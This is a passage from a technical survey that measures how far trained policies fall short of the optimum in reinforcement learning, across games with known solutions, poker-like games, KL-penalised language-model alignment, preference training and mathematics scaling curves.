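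Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that even exact gradients do not remove this dependence on the starting policy. They compare two runs that start from the same policy, with rewards that differ only on a set of answers it rarely gives. Each answer has a fixed feature vector, and training time T is the number of small steps multiplied by the step size. Suppose the feature vectors have length 1, the two rewards never differ by more than 1, and the starting policy gives those answers with a combined probability below about one in a million. Then at T = 1 the two policies are within 0.01 of each other in total variation.

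The runs in such a comparison produce almost the same policy even if the two objectives have completely different optima. Each further unit of training time lowers the permitted probability by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guarantee soon stops holding and a longer run can still find the rare answers.

### When a wrong reward helps

If a policy stalls because it shifts probability to a mediocre answer, lowering the reward for that answer should speed up training. In the three-answer example, suppose B earns 0 instead of its true reward of 0.5. C is still the best answer, so the optimal policy does not change. With exact gradients and steps of size 1, the policy comes within 0.1 of the best true reward after about 70 steps, compared with about 180 when trained on the true rewards.

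Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. They assume one best answer, one mediocre answer and otherwise only bad ones, each with its own logit. If p is the initial probability of the best answer, training on the true reward takes a time of at least order p^(−14/13). When the mediocre answer gets the lowest reward instead, training takes at most order 1/p. The difference in training time grows without limit as p shrinks, but the theorem establishes the direction of the effect better than its size, because the ratio of the two bounds grows only as p^(−1/13), which is about 3 when p is one in a million.

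If the mediocre answer's features point away from those of the best answer, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best answer. Learning the mediocre answer need not hinder progress toward the best one if their features point in a similar direction.

Shang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave partial credit, 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 only when the response satisfied both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the initial rates were similar, both rewards tended to work.

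In some cases with very unequal starting rates, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. Sampling is one possible reason. If B earns nothing in the three-answer example, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no reward, and the model learns nothing from them. With the true rewards, only the 43 per cent that consist entirely of As are uninformative. Withholding partial credit removes the trap, but also most of the signal until the model happens to produce a complete success.

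Shang and colleagues also used the theory to judge reward models. The usual test measures how often a reward model ranks a worse answer above a better one. They ignored such mistakes when the worse answers still scored below the policy's average, because training should not make those answers more likely. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared both tests with the gains in a simulated true reward. The new test usually predicted the gains better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

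## Measured gaps in games and control tasks

In some games and simulated environments, a program can compute the best possible score, or at least a score that some policy has reached. Researchers can then measure how far a trained policy falls short of that score instead of relying on theoretical bounds.

### Benchmarks with a known optimum

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduced BRIDGE, a set of 155 environments small enough to solve exactly. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the video-game benchmark Procgen and 33 small grid worlds. A program listed every reachable state in each environment, and the largest had tens of millions. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps, and the researchers cut some short to keep the lists manageable.

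They then trained PPO and DQN, an older method that learns to predict the value of each action, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. A policy one point below the maximum failed the test just as one that had learned nothing did, so the count does not show how large PPO's gap was in the other 60.

To find out what made some environments easy, the researchers computed Q, the expected later reward of each action, for a policy that always acts at random. They then checked whether taking the action with the highest such value in every state was already optimal. In 104 environments, about two thirds, it was:

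| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Best action under random play is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| It is not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 per cent of the environments in the first row and 29 per cent of those in the second. The policy gradient may explain the difference. An untrained network usually gives similar probabilities to all actions, so its first gradients depend on nearly the same values as these. If the values favour the right actions, training starts in the right direction.

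Ranking actions correctly by their average reward doesn't help if the differences are too small to detect. Suppose a task has ten steps with three actions each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1. Random play completes the sequence once in 19,683 attempts after the right first action, and never after a wrong one. The right action has the higher value, but a program would typically need thousands of episodes to detect the difference. If every right action before the first mistake earned 1 instead, the averages would be about 1.5 and 0, and a few episodes would be enough. Giving the same total reward at the end of the episode would not change these averages, so a delayed reward does not necessarily make a task hard.

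Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of difficulty, based on a simple planner. At each step, the planner tries every sequence of k actions and completes each one m times with random play. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return and moves on. With A actions and T steps, this requires T²Aᵏm steps of play, which equals T²A^H when H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H for which the planner finds the optimum.

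For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. With the best cut-off, the estimate T²A^H correctly predicted in 86 per cent of environments whether PPO would find the optimum, compared with 61 per cent for always predicting success. The planner needed fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the environments.

PPO therefore reached the exact optimum mostly in environments where the results of random play already showed which actions were best. The environments were also deterministic, with a fixed starting state, so PPO only had to learn one sequence of actions to play optimally. It did not have to generalise to unfamiliar situations, and the effective horizon does not measure that ability.

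### The best episode as a stand-in for the optimum

Most environments are too large to solve this way. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, instead compared the learned policy with the best episodes it produced during training. The problem is learning from experience if training produces good episodes that the policy fails to repeat, and exploration if training never produces them.

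The study tested PPO and DQN, with four random seeds, on Atari games, MinAtar (simplified Atari games), the survival game Craftax and simulated robots. The best experience from training typically scored two to three times as much as the learned policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is known for being hard to explore, the policy's average score stayed near zero although training repeatedly produced much better episodes. In the HalfCheetah running task, there was little difference between the best experience and the learned policy.

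For a group of five Atari games, Berseth scaled the difference so that 0 means the policy matches its best experience and 1 means it is no better than before training. The result was about 0.68 for both algorithms, so the policies had covered about a third of the distance from their starting score to the score of their best experience.

Chance can produce such figures even when nothing is wrong with the policy. Berseth usually defines the best experience as the average of the top 5 per cent of episodes. Suppose a perfect policy averages 100 points, with a standard deviation of 50 due entirely to chance in the game. If its scores follow a bell curve, its top 5 per cent average about 203. The best experience is about twice the policy's average, and the scaled difference is 0.51 if the untrained policy scored zero.

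To deal with this, Berseth also ran fully deterministic versions of two MinAtar games, Space Invaders and Breakout. Replaying the actions of the best episode in these versions gives the same score, so the optimum must be at least as high. The learned policies still scored below that. This is good evidence of a real gap in those two games, but it does not show how much of the 0.68 in the full Atari games is due to luck.

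Part of the gap in the deterministic games also came from DQN's exploration during training, when it sometimes takes a random action that can end a promising episode. When the program always took the action with the highest predicted value, its Breakout score came close to the top 5 per cent, so its training average had understated what the network had learned.

The measure can also miss a gap. In HalfCheetah, the small difference shows only that the policy could repeat its best runs. A policy that never discovered a faster way of running would get the same result.

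Berseth then added random network distillation, which gives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Scores rose, but so did the difference between the best episodes' scores and the policy's. Replacing a three-layer network with the much deeper ResNet-18 also increased this difference in two Atari games. Adding layers increased it in HalfCheetah, in tests of six depths from 4 to 256 layers.

Berseth concludes that optimisation gets harder both with larger networks and with a bonus added to the score. This is plausible for larger networks, especially in HalfCheetah, where a small network had almost no gap. The evidence from the bonus is weaker because a policy trained with it is no longer maximising the score alone, and more varied behaviour produces more extreme episodes by chance.

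### Exploitability in games with hidden information

In a two-player game, a policy's expected reward depends on the opponent, so J(π) has no single value. A common solution is to measure the result against the worst possible opponent. For a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, let J(π₁, π₂) be the first player's expected return. The exploitability of the pair is

½ [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ]

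Exploitability is what a perfect opponent would win on average against a policy, playing each side half the time. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy. It is therefore the suboptimality gap for worst-case return, averaged over the two sides.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each has an exploitability of 0.1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of games and loses 30 per cent.

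Ordinary self-play can fail badly in such games. If one policy favours rock, the other learns to play paper, the first switches to scissors, and the two may cycle indefinitely. Researchers therefore developed specialised methods. Fictitious play trains each new policy against the average of the earlier ones, while double oracle trains it against an equilibrium mixture of them. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done.

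Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested whether these methods are worth the effort. Earlier papers mostly reported exact exploitability for tiny games, such as a simplified poker with 936 information states (an information state is everything a player knows when choosing a move). The researchers wrote code that computes exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million information states. One was Liar's Dice. The other four were noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex, each under two sets of rules, with players unable to see each other's moves.

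"Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games" compared four specialised methods with three generic policy gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which adds KL penalties. It tested 50 settings of each method per game, with three seeds per setting, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each. Across 7,000 runs of ten million steps each, none of the specialised methods beat the generic ones. The double oracle method did especially badly. In all four board games, at least half of its settings had an exploitability of about 0.99 or more, meaning a perfect opponent would win nearly every game.

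The generic methods needed unusual settings to do well. An entropy bonus weighted between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best on average, while popular code libraries default to between 0 and 0.01. This may explain why earlier studies found PPO weak. Rudolph and colleagues consider the question unsettled, because they tested only one method from each specialised family and exploitability was still falling when training stopped.

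The generic methods were still well short of equilibrium. In a check of the researchers' MMD code, approximate exploitability was 0.14 in one version of noughts and crosses and 0.20 in one version of Hex. A form of CFR that stores a separate strategy for every information state reached about 0.001 or less in all four board games after 512 rounds, so these equilibria are computable, and the remaining exploitability comes from training a network on a limited number of samples.

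Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reduced one source of the error. Generalised advantage estimation includes noise from the random choice of later actions, even if the critic is perfect. Suppose one player plays heads and the other then chooses heads or tails at random, and the first player gets 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The advantage of heads is zero, but with λ = 1 the estimate is always 1 or −1. In many tasks this noise fades as the policy becomes less random, but in imperfect-information games the optimal policy is often random, so the noise can persist.

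Their method, VRPO, uses a critic that predicts the value of each action and averages over the actions the policy might have taken. In the coin example, an exact critic of this kind gives an advantage of exactly zero. Fan and Farina report exploitability more than 15 per cent below that of four tuned policy gradient methods. Their more detailed tests give the following figures, where "best rival" means the best of the four:

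| | VRPO, shared settings | Best rival, shared settings | VRPO, best regularisation | Best rival, best regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-move Hex | 0.079 | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Hidden-move noughts and crosses | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.089 | 0.103 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.092 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.102 |

The last two columns come from separate runs that varied the strength of a penalty that keeps policies close to random play. With the best penalty for each method, VRPO's lead shrinks to between 3 and 14 per cent, and in Liar's Dice it is smaller than the uncertainty. An exploitability of 0.09 remains after about four million training games. At that level, a perfect opponent would win about 54.5 per cent of the time in Liar's Dice, which has no draws.

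A stronger penalty moves the optimum of the training objective further from the equilibrium, but it can still produce a policy closer to the equilibrium because training works better. When the researchers cut the penalty to a fifth of its best strength, VRPO's exploitability roughly tripled, reaching 0.33 in Liar's Dice.

### Beating opponents and playing perfectly

In larger games, nobody can compute exploitability, so researchers report match results. Fan and Farina found that VRPO beat PerfectDou, previously the strongest program for the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, by an average of 0.15 points per game. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, VRPO won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the program Slumbot over a million hands, which Fan and Farina do not call a decisive win.

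These results do not show how close VRPO is to the optimum. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock beats always choosing scissors, yet it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. For the matches, Fan and Farina also made VRPO choose its most probable actions either always or much more often than in training. This removes leftover exploration, but it can also make a policy easier to exploit in games where good play has to be unpredictable.

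*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports both kinds of measurement for two simple chess endings, in which a king and rook or a king and queen must checkmate a lone king. The networks' weights did not come from gradient descent but from hand-derived rules, so the results do not measure the quality of training. They do show how much the choice of opponent matters:

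| | Mates against one search-based defender | Forced mates against every defence |
|---|---|---|
| King and rook | 61.79% | 8.66% |
| King and queen | 54.41% | 29.16% |

The rook network did better than the queen network against the single defender but much worse against all defences. A second version of each network, with the exact distance to mate stored in its weights, played perfectly. The architecture could therefore represent an optimal policy, so the first version's failures came from its weights.

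A perfect solver gives a useful error rate only if it scores the same thing as the training reward. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes a Connect Four solver that gives faster wins a higher score. On the standard board, winning immediately with seven discs already played scores 18, and winning one turn later scores 17. But if training gives a reward of 1 for any win, the slower win is also optimal. The Hex solver in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) avoids this problem because it does not report the distance to the win.

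A program that uses search may also play better than its network does alone. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, chooses each move by searching through possible continuations, using a network to suggest moves and predict the winner. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a test in a game small enough to list every position. AlphaZero played optimally with search, but its performance dropped considerably when it sampled moves directly from the network. The thesis concludes that AlphaZero had learned a policy good enough for search to correct, but not an optimal one.

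This test is somewhat harsh because moves are sampled, so a network that ranks the best move first will still sometimes play another. But part of the weakness was avoidable, since a modified training method, VISA-VIS, produced a significantly stronger network that also played optimally when combined with search.

Chess allows a similar comparison in endings with few pieces, for which tablebases list the exact result of every position. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used tablebases to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source AlphaZero-style program, both with search and with the network alone. They found several kinds of error, although the positions had only three or four pieces.

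In the small game, AlphaZero's predictions of the winner were also unreliable. The true value of a position was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so a squared error above 1 meant the network had predicted the wrong winner. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) found a cluster of errors above 1 and another above 3.5, where the network was confidently wrong. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited during training.

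## Measured gaps in language models

Nobody can list the perfect answers to an open-ended prompt the way a solver can list the best moves in a small game. But the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, called the tilted distribution, is a reweighted version of the base model. Researchers can therefore use samples from the base model to estimate how well the optimum would perform, then compare trained models with that estimate.

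### The highest reward for a given KL divergence

Engineers often compare training methods by plotting expected reward against the reverse KL divergence from the base model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the highest curve that any method could reach. Each point on the curve gives the reward and KL divergence of the tilted distribution for some β. No policy can earn a higher reward without a larger KL divergence, because it would then score better on the penalised objective than the tilted distribution, which is the optimum.

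The increase in expected reward from the base model to the optimum is a covariance under the base model:

E_π\*[r] − E_π_0[r] = Cov_π_0( r, exp(r/β)/Z )

This follows because the optimum multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β)/Z. Its expected reward is therefore the base model's average of r times that factor. The factor itself averages to 1, so subtracting the base model's expected reward leaves a covariance. The KL divergence needs only the same quantities:

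KL(π\*‖π_0) = E_π\*[r]/β − log Z

In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, the factors for A, B and C are 0.47, 3.50 and 25.9. The average of reward times factor is 0.416, and subtracting 0.055 gives a gain of 0.361. The KL divergence is 0.416/0.25 − 0.747 = 0.917, as before.

For a language model, a program estimates the exact averages by drawing many answers to each prompt from the base model and averaging over their scores. Repeating the calculation for many values of β gives the whole curve. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the estimated gain usually settled with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, although small values of β needed more.

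If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ√(2 KL), so doubling this limit takes four times the KL divergence.

A policy can fall below the limit even when its gradients are exact. In the three-answer example, ordinary gradient ascent reached an expected reward of 0.416 at a KL divergence of 1.44, where the limit is about 0.54.

### Trained models against the limit

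Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N with the limit. Best-of-N, which involves no training, draws N answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. In one task, Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts. In the other, Zephyr-7B answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and a reward model scored the answers for safety.

They estimated the limit from 10,000 base-model answers per prompt, let N go up to 10,000, and tried between 13 and 18 settings of each training method on each task. The largest gains in expected reward were:

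| | Safety | Share of limit | Summaries | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2.764 | | 0.387 | |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

PPO's figure for summaries comes from a run so noisy that the researchers left it out of their main plot.

Each number is a method's largest gain anywhere in the range of KL values, so the table does not compare methods at equal KL. The plotted curves do, and they also show all three training methods well below the limit at every KL value tested. The order of PPO and GRPO is less certain, because GRPO had the larger maximum on both tasks but PPO had the larger area under its curve with each of five random seeds. DPO's result calls for more caution because DPO learns from human comparisons, which may disagree with the reward model.

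At the high end, the near-perfect score of best-of-N is partly an artefact. With n samples per prompt, the estimated KL divergence cannot exceed log n, which is 9.21 for 10,000 samples, and the safety curve ends at 9.14. This close to the cap, nearly all the weight falls on the best answer in each set of 10,000, and best-of-10,000 also returns the best of 10,000 answers.

The true limit at a KL of 9.14 is probably higher. If rewards followed a bell curve, it would be 4.28 standard deviations above the base model's average, while the best of 10,000 answers would average only 3.85. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that small samples underestimate the limit at high KL. The trained models may therefore be even further from the optimum than the table suggests. At lower KL values, the curves from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincide, so the comparison is more reliable.

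The experiments did not test why training fell short. The researchers suggest that training may have used too few samples per prompt, or that the rewards may have been badly calibrated. In one pair of GRPO runs on the safety task, raising the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 64 increased the largest gain only from 2.066 to 2.083. But two runs listed with identical settings differed by almost 0.2, so this is weak evidence against the explanation that there were too few samples.

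GRPO's faulty KL penalty may explain less of the measured gaps than one would expect. In the three-answer example, GRPO's stationary policy scores below the base model on the penalised objective, yet its expected reward is only about 0.01 below the limit at its own KL divergence. Most of its error comes from moving too far from the base model, which does not appear as an error on a plot of reward against KL. A policy can therefore lie on the limit and still have a large suboptimality gap at the β the engineers chose.

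Both models are also small by current standards, and no comparable measurement settles whether larger models come closer.

### Why best-of-N comes so close

Suppose no two answers have the same reward, and let u be the proportion of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-N returns that answer if it is one of the N samples and the other N − 1 all score lower. For a model with very many possible answers, best-of-N multiplies the answer's base probability by about N uᴺ⁻¹, whereas the optimum multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. Both factors depend only on the reward and increase with it.

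The KL divergence from the base model has two parts. The first comes from changing how often each level of reward occurs, and the second from changing which answers occur at a given level of reward. The second part adds to the KL without raising the reward. It is zero for both best-of-N and the tilted distribution, but training can make it positive, because an update that favours good answers also changes other features of the text. If a base model begins its answers in two equally common ways and training eliminates one of them, the KL rises by log 2, or 0.69, even if the reward does not depend on the opening.

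The KL divergence of best-of-N is

log N − (N − 1)/N

when all rewards differ, and smaller when some are equal. For bell-curve rewards, this formula and the limit σ√(2 KL) give the following gains, in standard deviations:

| N | KL | Gain of best-of-N | Limit | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 95% |

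Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, found that when no two answers have the same reward, the two distributions are identical if and only if the amount by which an answer falls short of the highest possible reward follows an exponential distribution. A finite set of answers can meet this condition only approximately.

If every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-N matches the tilt exactly on each prompt for some value of β, because both raise the total probability of right answers and leave the proportions among them unchanged.

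In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), Yang, Salamatian and colleagues proved that best-of-N and the KL-constrained optimum have asymptotically equal expected rewards as answers get longer, if N grows exponentially with length. They assumed that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They showed that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by answer length, tends to zero, though the total divergence could still grow with length. The reward must also be a sum of local terms, which excludes a check of whether a whole proof is correct.

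*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant of best-of-N that sets N to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If rewards are uniformly distributed, this method's KL divergence exceeds the optimum's by at most 0.007 at the same expected reward. Ordinary best-of-N is already close, with an excess of at most about 0.023.

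These results all concern the reward as written. Khalaf and colleagues also show that when the reward is an imperfect proxy, the true quality of the answers can rise and then fall as N increases.

Best-of-N takes a lot of computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt, each scored by the reward model, to approach the high end of the limit. Each further unit of KL requires about 2.7 times as many answers, so a KL of 20 would take more than a billion. A trained model can move that far from its base model and still produce each answer in one attempt.

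### Estimating the distance to the optimum directly

The shortfall in reward also shows how far a policy is from the optimum. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy's KL is no greater than that of a tilted distribution π\*, and its expected reward is within ε of that distribution's, then KL(π‖π\*) is at most ε/β. In the three-answer example, at a point where β is about 0.21, the policy from ordinary gradient ascent has an expected reward about 0.12 below the limit and a KL divergence from the optimum of about 0.57.

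A more direct method estimates log Z and inserts it into two formulas:

KL(π‖π\*) = log Z − E_π[ r/β − log(π/π_0) ]

KL(π\*‖π) = E_π\*[ r/β − log(π/π_0) ] − log Z

KL(policy ‖ optimum) is the suboptimality gap divided by β. KL(optimum ‖ policy) averages over the optimum's answers, so it is large if the policy has stopped giving answers that the optimum gives often. For example, suppose the optimum sometimes answers C, and a policy gives A and B in the optimum's proportions but never C. At β = 0.25, KL(policy ‖ optimum) is only 0.30, which is a gap of 0.075, but KL(optimum ‖ policy) is infinite.

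Small batches usually miss the rare answers that contribute most to Z. In the example with β = 0.1, an engineer using a batch of eight samples that didn't include C would estimate the maximum of the objective, β log Z, as 0.26 instead of 0.55, and would therefore underestimate the gap of any trained policy by 0.29.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, reduce this problem by steering the samples while the model is still writing them:

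1. The program starts K answers at once and extends each by one token.
2. A learned "twist" function estimates how promising each partial answer is, given the reward it may eventually earn.
3. The program weights the partial answers accordingly, copies promising ones and drops weak ones.
4. It repeats these steps until the answers are complete, and multiplies the average weights from all the steps to estimate Z.

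The estimate of Z is unbiased even if the twist function is poor, though it is noisier. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of the estimate is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on log Z. An exact sample from the optimum also gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, log Z is known accurately.

Exact samples are generally hard to obtain. When the reward has an upper limit, a program can obtain them by filtering the base model's answers, as in the Bayesian interpretation of the objective, but it may discard almost every answer when β is small.

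Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring both divergences because PPO minimises only the first and may therefore drop some kinds of answer. A plot of reward against KL cannot show which answers a policy has dropped, but the second divergence can show that some are missing. The researchers applied their methods to generating undesirable text, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling in missing passages.

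### Ranking accuracy after preference training

A model trained on human comparisons can be checked more simply, by measuring how often it gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The share of pairs where it does so is its ranking accuracy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues compared this with the accuracy that the exact optimum would have in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024).

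If a proportion a of people prefer y_w to y_l, and people choose in the way DPO assumes, the optimum satisfies

π\*(y_w)/π\*(y_l) = ( π_0(y_w)/π_0(y_l) ) · ( a/(1 − a) )^(1/β)

The optimum ranks the pair correctly when this ratio is above 1. It can fail to do so if the base model strongly favours the rejected answer and β is large.

Chen and colleagues calculated the idealised accuracy on the AlpacaFarm validation set for a range of β values, and the table gives the median accuracy across them. The normalised columns use each answer's log-probability divided by its length, since long answers otherwise have very low probabilities.

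| | Actual, normalised | Idealised, normalised | Actual | Idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The shortfalls range from 19 percentage points for Gemma to 59 for Llama. The two models trained with DPO fall short by 44 points with normalisation and 57 without.

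Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to the DPO loss, which rarely corrects a ranking that the base model gets wrong. Suppose the base model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 10 higher than the preferred answer's, and β = 0.1. If training closes half of that difference, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.47, but the ranking is still wrong.

The idealised figures may be too high. If only a few people judged each pair, they would often all agree, even on pairs where a larger group might have split 80 to 20. The formula would then require an infinite probability ratio, whatever the base model preferred.

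Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to the suboptimality gap, which depends on the answers the policy itself generates. If the policy almost never generates either of two recorded answers, their order has almost no effect on the gap. A model could therefore rank recorded pairs at chance level and still be close to the optimum of the penalised objective. The low accuracies do show that these models fit recorded comparisons much less well than the exact optimum would.

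Chen and colleagues measured a similar separation between ranking accuracy and win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a model's answers to another model's. The two measures rose together while the policy was close to the base model, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from it.

### Where training beats best-of-N

A study of image generation appears to contradict the strong results for best-of-N. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained with a form of GRPO. The reward came from a program that detects objects and checks their number, colour and position. For each of 398 new prompts, one image from the trained model was compared with the best of 16 from the base model. A separate vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, picked the best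 of the 16.

A test planned in advance counted an image as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it. By that standard, best-of-16 was 9.3 percentage points behind a single image from the trained model. The size of the gap depended on the judge:

| Judge | Shortfall of best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| Both automatic judges must agree | 9.3 points |
| People, first check | 5.5 points |
| People, second check | 6.5 points |
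| Object detector, on the images from the first human check | About twice what people saw |
| Vision-language model, on the same images | None |

Using only the detector or only the vision-language judge would have given a misleading result. The detector resembled the training reward and missed more of the base model's correct images than of the trained model's. The vision-language judge accepted more of the picker's mistakes, as it resembled the picker.

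The type of prompt mattered even more. About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. People found a correct image among eight from the base model for 52 per cent of these prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92 per cent. For the other prompts, looking through up to three base-model images worked about as well as using one image from the trained model.

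Best-of-N could still be close to the limit, given these results. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.84 from the base model, while the trained model had only a small KL penalty and could move much further. The comparison therefore holds the number of samples fixed, not the KL divergence. The picker also made mistakes, so best-of-16 did not maximise the judges' scores. With a perfect picker, the base model needed about eight images to match one from the trained model.

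The trained model also solved some prompts that the base model rarely solves. With 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved three that the trained model did not. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved half of those 20. Best-of-16 uses about 16 times as much compute per prompt as the trained model, and Bhatnagar calculates that the savings would offset 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

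### Fitted ceilings on mathematics problems

The highest possible success rate is 1 on solvable problems whose answers a program can check, because a policy could answer all of them correctly. Trained models usually level off well below that, and researchers fit curves to predict where.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study such curves. They fitted the success rate R as a function of training computation C:

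R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / ( 1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ )

R is the success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. R_0 is its starting value and A is its ceiling. At C_mid the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely matched later results up to 100,000. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling.

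However, this ceiling depends on the training recipe, not the objective. In one comparison, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the network's final layer was calculated in a more precise number format, which reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training engines. The problems, reward and network size were the same, so 0.52 was not the best this network could do.

Other loss functions also raised the ceiling well above that of DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO's loss. Larger batches and longer answers raised it too, although both slowed early progress. A larger mixture-of-experts model reached a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of that model's reinforcement learning computation.

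Khatri and colleagues combined the best training choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, and then reversed the choices one at a time. Most reversals hardly changed the ceiling and mainly slowed training.

A ceiling of 0.61 is 0.39 short of a perfect success rate, but the fit cannot show the cause. The network may be unable to solve some problems within the length limit, training may have stalled, or the model may have learned the training problems without generalising to the new ones.

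A plateau may also be temporary. In the three-answer example, a curve fitted to the first 60 exact-gradient steps would put the ceiling near 0.5, but the expected reward later approaches 1 in the same run.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, explain why early data cannot show whether performance will level off. They model an answer as the choice of a strategy followed by its execution, and derive how training changes the probability of choosing a valid strategy. Over a limited range, the result is close to both Khatri and colleagues' curve, which levels off, and a straight line in the logarithm of computation, which has no ceiling.

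They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 200 steps on two sets of problems, one of mathematics alone and one of mathematics and code, and fitted both curves to each run. Both curves fitted very well and were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included code levelled off. The mathematics run shows that a fitted ceiling can be too low, although a straight line must eventually fail because a success rate cannot exceed 1.

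Success rates over many attempts also indicate how far a trained model is from the optimum. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy is at least as likely as the base model to solve any training problem, with or without a KL penalty. But Cheng and colleagues found that training often raised the success rate for one attempt while lowering the share of benchmark problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics.

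On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 attempts. The benchmark problems were outside the training set, so the losses on other tasks could come from poor generalisation as well as from incomplete optimisation.

### Pretraining and the unknown entropy of text

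In pretraining, a language model learns to predict human writing. Its loss is the entropy of the data distribution p plus the suboptimality gap, KL(p‖π). The loss is easy to measure on new text, but nobody knows p, so nobody can calculate its entropy and subtract it to find the gap.

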